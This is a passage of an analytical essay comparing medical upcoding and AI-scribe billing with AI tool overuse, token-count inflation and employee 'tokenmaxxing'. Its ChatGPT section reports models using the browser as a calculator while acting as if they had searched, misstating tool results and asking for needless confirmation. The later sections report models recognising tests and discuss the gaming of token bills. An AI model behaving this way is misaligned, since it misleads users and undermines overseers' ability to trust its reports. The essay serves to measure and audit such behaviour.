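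The evidence is less clear for hard problems. On AIME 2024, calls fell from 4.5 to 2.3 and accuracy fell from 40.0% to 35.8%. The test has only 30 problems, so the drop in accuracy is little more than one problem and could easily be chance. It could also mean that some of the lost calls were useful.

Zeng and colleagues also compare the number of calls during training with an estimated upper limit on reasonable use. They estimate this limit by taking the largest number of calls the model needed for a correct answer to each problem and averaging it over the problems. The trained models consistently exceeded the limit. This evidence is weaker because the limit comes from the models before the outcome reward, and a model that has since learned to solve harder problems may have good reason to make more calls.

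### Overuse that the reward may not explain

Some models call tools unnecessarily even without special training to use them. Zeng and colleagues had Qwen3-8B, an openly available model, attempt each mathematics problem 1,024 times without tools. When they gave it access to Python, it averaged 2.2 calls even on problems it had solved more than 90% of the time without help. They attribute this to the model misjudging what it can do without tools. An outcome reward would not necessarily correct this, because it doesn't penalize the calls.

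They also tested 16 models on GSM8K and counted a problem as easy for a model if the model solved it without tools in at least four of eight attempts. On easy problems, models trained with reinforcement learning to use tools averaged 1.42 tool calls, compared with 0.86 for ordinary open models. Reinforcement learning may have caused the greater tool use, but the models also differed in size and in other parts of their training.

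With tools available, accuracy on easy problems fell by an average of 3.3 percentage points for the models trained to use tools and 14.5 points for the ordinary open models. Some fall was likely even if the tools did no harm, because the researchers had chosen problems on which each model had just done well, and some of that success was luck.

Because GPT-5.2's accuracy without tools was 99.3%, luck can't explain much of its fall to 95.0% with tools. But GPT-5.2 made only 0.10 calls per problem, so more than 40% of the calls would have had to spoil an answer to account for the whole fall. The instructions that came with the tools may also have lowered accuracy, so these falls do not measure the harm from tool calls alone.

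### Why the same kind of reward gave opposite results

The outcome reward tripled the number of rounds of tool calls in the study by Zeng and colleagues but almost eliminated zooming in the study by Kim and colleagues. The first study counted rounds of calls and the second counted attempts with at least one call, but this difference can't explain such large changes in opposite directions.

A more likely reason is that Python helped more than zooming did. A program can do long calculations that a model often gets wrong without one, whereas a question about how two objects relate to each other may require the whole picture. If a model can already answer from the whole picture, zooming adds steps that can go wrong. Kim and colleagues do not report accuracy separately for attempts with and without a zoom, so this is a guess.

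The larger model's results in the mathematics study support this explanation. Its calls rose on the AIME problems, where it needed more help, and fell on GSM8K, where it was already right 91% of the time. However, ReTool-32B, a model of the same size trained with a similar method, made 2.5 calls per GSM8K problem. Evidently, an outcome reward does not always eliminate unnecessary calls on easy problems.

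How often a model uses tools at the start of training may matter too. In Sinha and colleagues' analysis, if two routes lead to correct answers equally often, training strengthens the more common one faster. At the start, Mini-o3 answered without zooming about 80% of the time, so this effect would have favoured not zooming. The mathematics models had first learned to imitate solutions that used Python, which probably made tool use the more common route. The same effect may help explain why Dong and colleagues' model kept its high rate of tool use in the second stage, while a model without the first stage stayed near one call per question.

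None of the three studies varied the starting rate alone, so the relative importance of these explanations is unknown. But both explanations imply that an outcome reward has no fixed tendency to increase tool use. The bonus had a more predictable effect in Kim and colleagues' experiments, where it raised the tool-use rate from 20% and 40% to 100% or close to it.

### Two behaviours in ChatGPT

The experiments so far used fairly small models that researchers could train repeatedly. Outsiders can rarely compare versions of widely used products that were trained with different rewards, but OpenAI has published figures on how often some unwanted behaviours occur. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, measured these rates to check forecasts made with conversations from earlier models. They used about 200,000 ChatGPT conversations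 with GPT-5.2 from December 2025 and January 2026, and about 700,000 with GPT-5.4 from March 2026. Another AI model graded the last response in each conversation.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, per 100,000 turns | GPT-5.4, per 100,000 turns |
|---|---|---|
| Using the browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched | 11.0 | 35.2 |
| Asking for needless confirmation or clarification instead of finishing the task | 45.0 | 17.6 |

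OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) classes the browser behaviour and needless confirmation as deceptive, and notes that earlier research had found both in GPT-5.1. Both are rare in GPT-5.4, at about one turn in 2,800 for the browser behaviour and one in 5,700 for needless confirmation.

Williams and colleagues call the browser behaviour "calculator hacking". The model uses the browser, its research tool, to do arithmetic and then behaves as if it had looked something up. A count of browser calls would include this as a search, and the user may trust the answer more than they should.

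A needless request for confirmation is closer to ordinary overuse. An agent only wastes time when it asks whether to begin a task the user has just described, though asking before it deletes a file can prevent a serious mistake. The grader counted only requests it labeled needless, so the rate measures overuse better than the total number of questions would, as long as those labels were correct.

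Williams and colleagues also tracked a behaviour that resembles upcoding, in which the model misstates what a tool returned or claims that a tool produced a result when it didn't. The rate was 65.0 per 100,000 turns in GPT-5.2 and 206.8 in GPT-5.4. In both models, this was about six times as common as calculator hacking, in which browser calls only looked like searches.

These figures do not show that a tool reward caused any of the behaviours. Williams and colleagues call calculator hacking a form of reward hacking, but they do not identify the reward or trace needless confirmation to one. Factors other than training may also have contributed to the changes between models. OpenAI updated its instructions to the models while they were in use, and the rates of many behaviours varied considerably from week to week. The rates are also per turn, not per browser call. If GPT-5.4 used its browser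 three times as often as GPT-5.2, the rate of calculator hacking could triple even if the share of browser calls that were misused stayed the same.

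## What happens when AI writes the bill, or is itself billed by the token?

AI tools are reducing the work of documentation, and that work has limited how much extra coding is worthwhile. An *AI scribe* listens to a doctor's conversation with a patient and drafts the clinical note. Some scribes also suggest billing codes. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, cites a survey in which the share of clinicians using AI for notes or coding rose from 21% in 2024 to 28% in 2026.

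AI is itself sold by the token. Sellers can profit from a higher token count, and some employers have used the count to judge their staff.

### Visits, codes and revenue after adoption

US insurers pay for an office visit according to its level, from 1 to 5. The level depends mainly on how complex the doctor's decisions were or how long the visit took. For an existing patient, a level 3 visit is assigned 1.30 *work relative value units*, which measure the doctor's own work when the fee is calculated, and a level 5 visit is assigned 2.80. The note is the main evidence for the level, so a fuller note can justify a higher fee for the same visit.

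Three studies compared changes among doctors who had an AI scribe with changes among doctors who did not yet have one. *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity* (Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues, 2026) covers 1.2 million visits at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues) follows 8,581 clinicians at five academic centres, including UCSF, so the two studies overlap. *AI Adoption and Productivity in Healthcare* (Aslim, Hoffmann and Yin, 2026) covers 1,868 doctors in another hospital network.

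| Study | Extra visits per week | Extra revenue per clinician per year |
|---|---|---|
| Holmgren and colleagues | 0.80 | $3,044 |
| Rotenstein and colleagues | 0.49 | about $2,000, office-visit fees only |
| Aslim and colleagues | about 1.3 | about $13,600 |

The last figure is a gain of 35 work units a month, converted to dollars at the price Holmgren and colleagues used. HIT Consultant reports that the scribe vendor Ambience claims a similar amount, more than $13,000 per clinician a year.

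At UCSF, relative value units rose by 5.8% and visits by 2.8%, according to UCSF's own summary. About half of the gain therefore came from seeing more patients. Only the other half, worth roughly $1,500 a year, could reflect upcoding, though more services or more accurate codes could also explain it. At the five centres, the extra revenue was about $79 for each extra visit, roughly the price of an ordinary office visit, so the extra visits could account for nearly all of it.

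The much larger estimate by Aslim and colleagues has the advantage that their network decided when each doctor got access, whereas in the other studies most doctors with a scribe had opted in. But the estimate is hard to reconcile with their explanation of the gain. Doctors saw five or six more patients a month, and level 4 and 5 visits rose by about three a month. Six extra visits at level 5 would add 16.8 work units, and moving three existing visits from level 3 to level 5 would add 4.5, for a total of 21.3, well short of the estimated 35. Procedures may explain the rest, but Aslim and colleagues had yet to analyse the full records.

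Diagnoses per visit have risen too. Dai, Kvedar and Polsky (2025), in *Policy brief*, cite a study at Texas Oncology where the average rose from 3.0 to 4.1 with a scribe. At Riverside Health in Virginia, diagnoses that count towards Medicare Advantage risk scores rose by 14% per visit, though that figure comes from the scribe's vendor.

The longest series of billing data on AI scribes comes from Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing Warrants Examination*, which covers six health systems that had announced they were adopting scribes. Between 2018 and 2024, the share of visits billed at level 4 or 5 rose by 7 to 12 percentage points for existing patients and by about 12 to 20 points for new ones. There was no comparison group. Scribes probably explain only part of the increase, because most adoption came near the end of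 the period, the rules for choosing a level changed in 2021, and high-level visits were becoming more common in doctors' offices generally.

### Fuller records or upcoding?

AI scribes may be correcting years of underbilling. Dai and colleagues point out that busy doctors leave out long-standing conditions and understate how complex their decisions were. Trilliant Health adds that some may have chosen low codes for fear of prosecution. Alternatively, scribes may be helping doctors justify codes their visits don't merit, and some vendors advertise higher revenue.

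An AI scribe can reduce underbilling and increase upcoding at the same time. Suppose 40 of a doctor's 100 visits qualify for level 4, but she bills only 30 of them at that level because her notes are thin. With the scribe, she bills 50. Her insurer sees 20 more level 4 visits, of which 10 would have been underbilled without the scribe and 10 are upcoded.

Aslim and colleagues say that the shift to higher levels in their data reflects care that doctors delivered. They infer this from the scribe's ability to capture more of each visit, but they didn't compare bills with visits. Trilliant Health considers fraud unlikely because it would take some kind of conspiracy across unrelated health systems. But German hospitals didn't need to conspire to shave grams off newborns' recorded weights, because they all faced the same payment rule.

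The best evidence would be the recordings. An expert coder who had not seen the bills could listen to a sample of visits and assign a level to each. If the bills were systematically higher, doctors were upcoding. To find out how much doctors had underbilled before, researchers would also need to record visits by doctors without scribes, because ordinary visits leave no recording. Dai and colleagues recommend random audits that compare the audio with the signed note. But these audits would have to be quick. The network that Aslim and colleagues studied keeps recordings for only 30 days, so an insurer that questioned a bill months later would have no recording to check.

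UCSF's insurance claims give weaker evidence. Insurers did not deny more claims after doctors adopted scribes, which suggests that the notes supported the billing codes. But a well-written note can lead an insurer to approve a claim even if the visit was less complex than the note implies.

A code can also match the recording even when the doctor provided no extra care. HLTH (2026) describes tools that search a patient's whole chart for billable conditions that a doctor mentioned but never formally listed. If a patient mentions an old illness in passing, the diagnosis may be true even though the doctor did nothing about it. Data on prescriptions, referrals and tests would help show whether doctors acted on what the software recorded.

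*Psychiatric Documentation and Management in Primary Care With Artificial Intelligence Scribe Use* (2026) provides data from 20,302 notes on annual check-ups in Massachusetts. The notes that AI scribes drafted contained more psychiatric symptoms than notes from similar visits without a scribe, yet the odds that the doctor made a new psychiatric diagnosis, prescribed an antidepressant or referred the patient were 17% lower. The extra symptoms may have been too mild to treat, and the language model that the researchers used to rate symptoms may have given longer notes higher ratings. The fuller notes were not upcoding, because new diagnoses were among the actions that, as a group, became less common.

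### How insurers have responded

Insurers are already lowering payments for high-level visits without waiting for audits. Dai and colleagues report that in October 2025 Cigna began reducing many level 4 and 5 claims by one level unless the documentation clearly supports the higher one, and that Aetna Better Health conducts similar reviews. Advisory Board (2026) quotes Caroline Pearson, who heads the Peterson Health Technology Institute, as saying that investors, insurers and providers privately agree that scribes increase coding intensity. She says many insurers now look for doctors with unusually many high-level bills and pay those bills one level lower, a difference of about $50 a visit. At that rate, downgrading little more than one visit per doctor per week would cancel UCSF's entire gain.

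A rule that targets unusual billers also relies on form. It penalises a doctor whose patients really are sicker, and it misses upcoding if all doctors start billing higher levels together. Insurers can respond to a general increase by cutting their basic rates, and Medicare can similarly deduct more from private plans' risk scores. Dai and colleagues warn that these broad cuts would also affect small practices that never adopted a scribe.

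### Three ways to sell more tokens

Most companies that sell access to language models charge a fixed price per token. A seller whose price exceeds its computing cost has three ways to earn more from the same request.

An AI seller paid by the token can generate more text than the buyer needs, which is overuse. The buyer can see the extra text and switch to another seller. Long answers are weak evidence that a seller is padding them for profit, because training with a reward model can lengthen answers even if nobody pays by the token.

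It can also report more tokens than the model generated, which is a form of upcoding.

The third option is to hide the tokens. Many models write out long reasoning before they answer, and sellers often show only a summary of it, partly to protect their methods. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) quotes documentation in which OpenAI states that it charges for hidden reasoning as output. In the paper's example, a request produced 2,624 reasoning tokens and an answer of roughly 330, so the buyer could not see almost nine-tenths of the output they paid for.

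Hidden reasoning makes both kinds of abuse harder to detect. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) defines *token inflation* as adding hidden tokens to the bill without necessarily improving the answer. The seller might overstate the count or have the model produce filler, which would be empty performance. *CoIn* (2025) proposes that an independent auditor check the hidden text, and its method caught up to 94.7% of inflated counts in tests. *Token Inflation* (2026) argues that more transparency cannot guarantee an accurate count while the seller controls the evidence.

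### Why a price per token rewards misreporting

A seller can inflate the token count even when the buyer sees every word. Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) note in *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* that the same text can be divided into tokens in several ways. If a model writes "Damascus" as two tokens (Dam and ascus), the seller can claim that it wrote four (Da, ma, s and cus) and charge the buyer twice as much for the same word.

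In their model, leaving aside any cost of the deception itself,

profit = price per token × tokens reported − cost per token × tokens generated

Reporting an extra token raises the seller's revenue but not its cost. Suppose a seller charges $10 per million tokens and spends $6 to generate them. If it generates a million tokens and reports the count honestly, it makes a profit of $4. Overstating the count by 10% raises its revenue to $11 and its profit to $5, a 25% increase in profit.

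Competition can strengthen the temptation to overreport tokens. A dishonest seller could advertise a price per token 20% below an honest rival's and report 25% more tokens than it used. It would earn the same revenue per answer while appearing cheaper, and would probably attract the rival's customers.

How much a seller could overcharge without being detected depends on what it must disclose. If it discloses nothing about how the model chose its tokens, it could bill for as many as one token per character, or eight for "Damascus". Artola Velasco and colleagues therefore considered a stricter case, in which the seller must reveal the probability of every possible next token. Many models pick each token from a shortlist of the most likely ones, just long enough for their combined probability to reach a set level, p. An unusual split such as Da, ma, s, cus will often include a token that was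 not on the shortlist, and the buyer could then prove that the report was false.

They showed that finding the longest division that would pass this test is *NP-hard*, which means no known method can do it quickly in every case. But a dishonest seller doesn't need the longest one. The researchers wrote a simple program that splits a few tokens, checks whether the result would pass, and reports the true count if it would not. They tried it on a small Llama model's answers to 600 real user requests.

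| Shortlist level p | Largest undetected overcharge |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 11.2% |
| 0.95 | 1.8% |
| 0.90 | 0.28% |

A lower p shortens the shortlist, leaving fewer places to hide a false split. The program worked when the model's *temperature*, which controls the randomness of its choices, was above 1.0. Such settings are common for creative writing, and these figures come from a temperature of 1.3. An overcharge of 11.2% is therefore possible under particular conditions, but it is not an estimate for ordinary use.

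Artola Velasco and colleagues propose charging by the character instead. To remove the incentive to misreport, the price of a text must be the same however the seller claims to have divided it into tokens. Because one permitted division is into single characters, the price of any token must equal the sum of the prices of its characters. If every character costs the same, the bill is the number of characters times that price, and the buyer can check it by counting the characters.

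A seller that switches to charging by the character can keep its average profit by multiplying its old price per token by the average number of tokens per character. At $10 per million tokens and a quarter of a token per character, it would charge $2.50 per million characters. Its profit would vary from answer to answer. In one test, 92% to 94% of answers remained profitable. The unprofitable ones included many in languages other than English, which need more tokens for the same number of characters, so a seller might be tempted to serve those users less well.

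Artola Velasco and colleagues acknowledge that pricing by the character does not stop a seller from padding its answers. It also helps little when the reasoning is hidden, because a buyer who cannot see the text cannot count its characters either.

These findings concern what a seller could gain by misreporting tokens, and they are not evidence that any company does it. In the experiments, the researchers themselves acted as the dishonest seller, using openly available models, and they give no example of an AI company misreporting tokens. They argue that contracts and reputation may not be enough protection, because companies in other industries have cheated despite both. That is a reason to audit token counts, even without evidence of misreporting.

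### Employees ranked by tokens

Employers have also begun to measure staff by their token counts. There is direct evidence of overuse in this case, though it comes from press reports rather than controlled studies.

Amazon set a target for more than 80% of its developers to use AI every week, and in 2026 it began tracking token use on internal leaderboards. The Decoder's *"Tokenmaxxing" spreads at Amazon as employees game internal AI leaderboards*, which relays reporting by the Financial Times, describes employees who had AI agents do unnecessary tasks to raise their totals. Amazon told staff that the figures would not affect performance reviews, but employees said managers were looking at them anyway.

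A Meta employee built a leaderboard of the 250 heaviest token users among more than 85,000 staff, with titles such as "Token Legend" (Munis, 2026). Staff used more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, an average of about 700 million each. Some left agents running for hours to increase their totals, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees compete for token consumption on an internal AI leaderboard*. The Week's *Tokenmaxxing* reports that the leaderboard is no longer online. Meta's management had not created it, and the reported prizes were digital badges and titles, so rewards with no cash value seem to have been enough to make some staff use more tokens.

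The two measures at Amazon reward different behaviour. An employee can meet a weekly target with a single request, but every extra token counts on a leaderboard. The leaderboard is therefore more likely to encourage people to leave agents running, and the reports of waste come from there.

Employers have a reason to encourage use. Fortune (2026) quotes the argument that most people will not try something new without an incentive, and a few weeks of wasted tokens may be worth it to teach staff a useful tool. Sonya Huang, a partner at the investment firm Sequoia Capital, has said that everybody should be maximising tokens. But Michael Burry, an investor who bet against the US housing market before 2008, calls the practice overconsumption driven by quotas.

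The reports from Amazon and Meta count tokens, not finished work, so they don't show whether output rose with use. Other evidence is just as limited. *'You just hired a million bad employees'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) mentions an executive who estimated that token spending had risen from $20,000 in December to $1 million in July and who had no plans to restrain it. Whether that fiftyfold increase was worthwhile depends on what the company got for it. *Cognition CEO says tech companies got 'carried away' with token leaderboards* (Rogelberg, 2026) cites research in which AI saved employees time that they did not always turn into more output. Cognition's chief executive too recommends judging employees by their output, although his company sells an AI coding tool and he had little commercial reason to criticise heavy use.

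It is also unclear how common the waste was. SemiAnalysis considers the best-known stories overstated and says it did not find the same poor incentives at other organisations. It reports that companies have since moved from targets to budgets, which start at $250 a month. Some employees now make their budget last longer by shifting work to Microsoft's Copilot, for which their employer pays a flat subscription.

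### What counts as a resolved task?

A buyer could pay for results instead of tokens. Artola Velasco and colleagues cite a proposal by Saig, Einav and Talgam-Cohen to pay AI providers according to performance, so that a provider gains less by secretly substituting a cheaper model. A shop, for example, might pay a fixed fee for each customer question an AI agent resolves. The seller would then pay for every token itself and have no reason to pad its answers or inflate the token count.

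But someone still has to decide which questions were resolved, usually from visible signs. Suppose 1,000 customers contact the shop's agent. It solves 600 problems, passes 200 customers to a human, and frustrates the other 200 so much that they give up. If "resolved" means that the customer did not write again or reach a human, the shop pays for 800 resolutions, a third more than it received. The seller can also increase its income by making it harder to reach a human, which is worse for customers than a long answer.

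The shop could instead pay only when a customer clicks a button to confirm that the problem is solved. If 40% of satisfied customers click, the shop pays for 240 resolutions and the seller goes unpaid for the other 360. The seller might raise its price to make up for this, or pester customers to click.

A fixed fee per resolution also has the weaknesses of a fixed payment per hospital case. Easy questions are the most profitable, so the seller gains by answering many of them and passing the hard ones to the shop's own staff. It can also gain by billing one complicated request as three simple ones. If a customer would have found the answer on the shop's help page anyway, the shop pays for a resolution it didn't need, even though the problem was solved.

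## How can overuse caused by a proxy be told from justified use?

An insurer might pay for therapy by the minute because it can't easily measure patients' need for it. The data a proxy generates, such as bills or logs of tool calls, therefore rarely show which actions were unnecessary. To find overuse, researchers have to compare those data with something else, such as the patient's chart or the model's performance without its tool. Bunching at a payment threshold is good evidence that payment changed behaviour, but it doesn't show whether the extra care helped anyone.

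### More hours than a week contains

The simplest comparison is with the length of a week. Fang and Gong (2017), in *Detecting Potential Overbilling in Medicare Reimbursement via Hours Worked*, calculated how long doctors would have needed to provide everything they billed to Medicare:

hours = sum over all services of (time per service × number of times billed)

Some billing codes come with a typical time. For example, the five codes for a new patient's office visit range from a 10-minute visit, which paid $31.09 in 2012, to a 60-minute visit, which paid $145.81. For services without a stated time, Fang and Gong estimated one from the work relative value units. Where they had several estimates, they used the lowest.

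Suppose a doctor sees 125 new patients a week for 20 minutes each, which takes about 42 hours. If she bills every visit under the 60-minute code, her bills add up to 125 hours a week. If she uses the 30-minute code instead, they add up to 62.5 hours and do not stand out, although she is still overcharging for every visit.

Fang and Gong flagged 2,292 doctors in 2012 and 2,120 in 2013 for billing more than 100 hours a week, about 2.7% and 2.6% of the doctors who billed at least 20 hours. In 2012, 615 doctors billed at least 168 hours, the number of hours in a week. The 100-hour threshold seems generous because the data covered only traditional Medicare, which on average accounts for less than a third of a doctor's services.

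The method can detect upcoding but not overuse. A doctor who spends 40 hours a week on unnecessary visits and bills them accurately will not appear on the list. Fang and Gong left out unnecessary care because it is harder to detect and more open to dispute.

Even as a test for upcoding, the method depends on accurate counts and times. Matsumoto, an economist at the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, found problems with both in a 2020 comment published under the same title. Often one practitioner removes a cataract and another handles the 90 days of follow-up. Some who handle the follow-up enter the number of days where the form asks for the number of services. The original calculation counted an entry of 90 as 90 complete operations, worth 766.8 work units, when the follow-up was worth about 1.7.

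The payments show that these entries were not attempts to charge for 90 operations. Flagged practitioners entered an average count of 39 on claims for follow-up after standard cataract surgery, compared with 10 for other busy practitioners, but Medicare paid the two groups about the same per claim, $56 and $51.

The service times were also too long. Some that Fang and Gong believed came from direct observation were existing estimates based on surveys of doctors, who have a reason to overstate their times because longer times can justify higher fees. The observers had not yet collected any data. The computer code also contained errors.

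Matsumoto repeated the analysis with claims for a 5% sample of patients, scaled up to estimate each doctor's total hours. Without corrections, this method flagged 2,614 doctors for 2013. Correcting the times reduced the number to 1,903, and adjusting the counts reduced it to 975. Many of the remaining doctors had billed for procedures that they might have shared with someone else, so being flagged does not show that a doctor overbilled.

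In their reply, Fang and Gong (2020) acknowledged errors and the overcounting of some services but disputed the size of Matsumoto's adjustment, arguing that his sample was noisy and possibly biased. When they corrected the times but not the counts in the online appendix, the number of flagged doctors fell by only about 20%, to 1,845 in 2012 and 1,683 in 2013. They maintain that their main findings about who was flagged still hold.

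At least one of those findings is doubtful. Optometrists made up 567 of the 1,845 practitioners on the corrected list for 2012. They often provide follow-up care after cataract surgery, so the counting problem that the appendix left uncorrected could explain much of their presence on the list. It could also explain why flagged practitioners earned $102 per hour, compared with $178 for others. Billing for imaginary hours at low rates would reduce a practitioner's apparent hourly income, but so would counting 90 days of follow-up as 90 operations.

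The original study also compared how flagged and unflagged doctors chose among codes for the same kind of service. Flagged doctors used middle- and high-level codes more than others did where moving up a level brought an unusually large increase in work units, and less where it brought a small one, which suggests they were responding to payment. After the corrections, the result for middle-level codes remained strong, but the result for high-level codes was small enough to be due to chance.

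A buyer of AI services could use a similar test to check a bill for hidden tokens. If a model can generate at most 200 tokens a second, a response that took ten seconds cannot contain more than 2,000. A bill for 3,000 would be false, but a bill for 1,900 would pass even if the model had generated only 1,000. The test would also miss padding, because the model does generate the extra tokens.

### Changing only the form of an answer

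A reward model can give longer answers higher scores without favouring length itself. Suppose it gives two points for each relevant fact and nothing for length, and each fact takes about 50 words to explain. Answers with more relevant facts will then tend to be longer and score higher. Researchers often begin testing for a length preference by checking whether longer answers get higher scores, but this can be misleading because the extra points may come from the facts.

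| Answer | Words | Relevant facts | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 100 | 2 | 4 |
| Long answer | 200 | 4 | 8 |
| Short answer, padded | 200 | 2 | 4 |

In a set of answers like the first two, length and score are perfectly correlated, even though length has no effect on the reward model's score. The padded answer shows that length has no effect, because its score stays at 4 when its length doubles.

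Comparing the scores of different answers can also hide a reward for length. Suppose a reward model gives one point per fact and one point per 100 words. A concise answer with four facts in 100 words scores 5, and a rambling answer with two facts in 300 words also scores 5. These scores show no relationship with length, but padding the concise answer to 300 words would raise its score to 7.

Such a test works only if the rewrite changes nothing else, so Bharadwaj and colleagues rewrote each answer twice. Suppose the original scores 4.0 and a language model's padded version scores 4.6, but 0.5 of the gain comes from better grammar. If the model then shortens the padded version and keeps the better grammar, the result scores 4.5. The difference between the two rewrites is 0.1, which is the effect of length. Comparing the padded version with the original would have put that effect at 0.6.

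Double rewriting can still misestimate the effect of length if the second rewrite improves the text further. If it adds another 0.2, the shortened version scores 4.7 and the apparent effect of length becomes −0.1. Small effects are therefore less trustworthy than large ones, particularly when a single language model wrote all the rewrites.

Paired answers show which features raise the reward model's score. To show that a feature raises the score too much, researchers also need to know how much readers value that feature. Without people's judgements of the same pairs, the preference for lists that Bharadwaj and colleagues found would have looked as suspicious as the preference for padding, which readers did not share.

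The closest medical equivalent is the laboratory experiment described earlier, which varied the payment but kept the imaginary patients and the benefits of treating them the same.

### Taking the tool away

Researchers can give a language model the same question with and without a tool and compare the results, but a doctor can't compare how the same patient would do with and without treatment at the same time.

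Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025), in *SMART*, built a measure of overuse on this comparison. Let α be the share of all questions that the model answers correctly without tools. Let β be the share of those questions on which it calls at least one tool when tools are available. The tool overuse rate is

O = α × β

If a model can answer 80 of 100 questions without tools but calls a tool on 50 of those 80, then α is 0.8, β is 0.625 and O is 50%. Qian and colleagues found a rate above 50% for Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. The model answered some questions correctly without tools but incorrectly with them.

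They also tested two agent systems, XAgent and AgentGPT, on 50 GSM8K problems that could be answered without tools. They told both systems to use tools only when necessary, but XAgent still used its file system 35 times and Python 7 times, and AgentGPT used Python 16 times. The systems took about ten times as long as the underlying GPT model alone. Some of the waste was easy to recognise. XAgent saved results unnecessarily, and AgentGPT called a code-writing tool after it had already produced its answer.

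The overuse rate can mislead when used to compare models. A model that can answer 90% of questions without tools, but calls a tool on half of those questions, has a rate of 45%. A model that can answer only 40% without tools has a lower rate, 40%, even though it calls a tool on every one of those questions. For such comparisons, β is more informative.

A single attempt without tools is also a poor way to judge whether a model needs them. Suppose a model always calls a calculator, and each call reduces the net benefit by 5% of the value of a correct answer.

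| Kind of problem | Accuracy without calculator | Accuracy with calculator | Is the call worth its cost? | Share of calls counted as overuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95% | 95% | No | 95% |
| Moderate | 60% | 95% | Yes | 60% |
| Impossible | 0% | 0% | No | 0% |

The measure counts most calls on the moderate problems as overuse because, more often than not, the model would have been right without the calculator. But the model can't predict when it will be right, and the calculator greatly improves its chances. The measure counts none of the calls on the impossible problems as overuse, although all of them are wasted. It also treats ten calls on the same question as if they were one.

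Testing the model several times on each problem without tools, as Zeng and colleagues did, helps to separate problems it can reliably solve from those it solved by luck. Measuring its accuracy with the tool as well would identify useless calls on problems it can't solve even with the tool. This takes far more computing, so a developer might do it only for a sample of questions.

None of these measurements shows whether a tool bonus or something else led the model to call the tool.

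### Reading the record

Doctors can't withhold treatment just to measure overuse, so insurers ask experts to judge from the patient's record whether the treatment was needed. Medicare's Comprehensive Error Rate Testing programme does this every year for a random sample of about 50,000 claims. Reviewers request the provider's documentation and decide whether Medicare should have paid.

Fang and Gong report that in 2012 the reviewers disapproved 18.93% of claims under Part B, the part of Medicare that covers doctors' services. By value, 12.1% of payments were improper, including a small share that were too low. Neither figure measures the rate of overuse, because reviewers can reject a claim for a wrong code or incomplete documentation as well as for treatment that seems unnecessary. The rejected claims can therefore include appropriate treatment that a doctor forgot to document.

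Reviewers also make mistakes, which matter more when overuse is uncommon. If 100 of 1,000 treatments are unnecessary, a reviewer who rejects 80% of the unnecessary treatments and 10% of the necessary ones will reject 80 unnecessary treatments and 90 necessary ones. The estimated rate of overuse would then be 17% instead of 10%, and more than half of the denied payments would be for necessary treatments.

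A second, independent reviewer with the same error rates would expose the problem by agreeing with only 73 of the first reviewer's 170 rejections. An insurer that has only one reviewer read each record can't see this disagreement. A RAND panel's ratings can reduce the disagreement, but reviewers may still differ about which description fits a patient.

Record review and the hours test can reach very different conclusions. Fang and Gong compared how strongly each method associated 1,621 billing codes with improper billing and found a correlation of only 0.13. One reason is that reviewers look at one claim at a time, so a doctor who billed for a 125-hour week could pass review with a convincing note for every visit. The counting errors that Matsumoto found may also have weakened the correlation.

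Because reading records is slow, auditors often use billing data to decide whose records to read. HHS OIG's *Medicare Improperly Paid Selected Optometrists for Services Provided to Enrollees at Nursing Facilities* (2025) began with complex nursing-home visits, which optometrists do not usually bill. Medicare had paid 200 optometrists $4.7 million for these visits over three years, and the auditors examined the 15 who had received 72% of the money. This is an efficient way to find improper payments, but the results are weak evidence about the other 185 optometrists, because the auditors chose the 15 for their unusually high billing.

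AI developers can automate the review by having one model grade another's responses. Williams and colleagues did this for the ChatGPT behaviours described earlier, such as using the browser as a calculator. For misaligned behaviour, their graders could read the model's private reasoning as well as its answer, which is more than a medical reviewer can learn from a chart. Reading the reasoning helps only as long as it reveals what the model is doing, and Williams and colleagues warn that future models may reason less openly.

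Measuring rare behaviours requires a very accurate grader. GPT-5.4's rate of using the browser as a calculator was 35.2 per 100,000 turns. A grader that wrongly flagged one turn in 10,000 would add 10 to that rate.

### Replaying old conversations

The methods described so far are for finding overuse after it has happened. Williams and colleagues tried to predict it before a model's release, using a method they call *deployment simulation*. They take a real conversation with an earlier model, cut it off after one of the user's messages and have the new model write the next response. They repeat this many times, grade the responses and use the share that shows a behaviour to forecast how common it will be after release.

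Ordinary tests are a weaker basis for a forecast, partly because models can often detect that they are being tested. When a separate copy of GPT-5.2 classified transcripts of the model's work, it labeled at least 98.9% of those from traditional tests as tests, compared with only 5.1% of simulated conversations and 5.4% of real ones.

An insurer can do something similar by running last year's claims through a new payment formula. But this assumes doctors will treat and code patients as they did before, so it leaves out any overuse the new formula would cause. A deployment simulation can show changes in the new model's behaviour because that model writes its own response.

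Williams and colleagues later simulated the release of GPT-5.1, the first model to use the browser as a calculator, and concluded that their automated audit would have found the behaviour before release. They call this limited evidence because it covers only one relatively common behaviour, which they already knew about.

Forecasting how often a behaviour will occur is harder. Williams and colleagues finalized their forecasts for GPT-5.4 after its release but before looking at the results.

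| Behaviour, per 100,000 turns | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using the browser as a calculator | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Misstating tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |

The forecast for the browser behaviour was about 21 times too low, the largest error among the 20 behaviours tracked. The rate was expected to fall, but it tripled. Assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2 would have been off by a factor of about three. The forecast for needless confirmation, which is closer to ordinary overuse, was much more accurate.

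To find out why the forecasts were wrong, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 respond again to conversations from its own release. Because the users' requests were the same, any remaining difference between the simulated and actual rates had to come from the simulation. The simulation was the main cause of the largest errors, including the one for the browser behaviour. They estimate that with a perfectly realistic simulation, no forecast would have been off by more than a factor of about 2.5.

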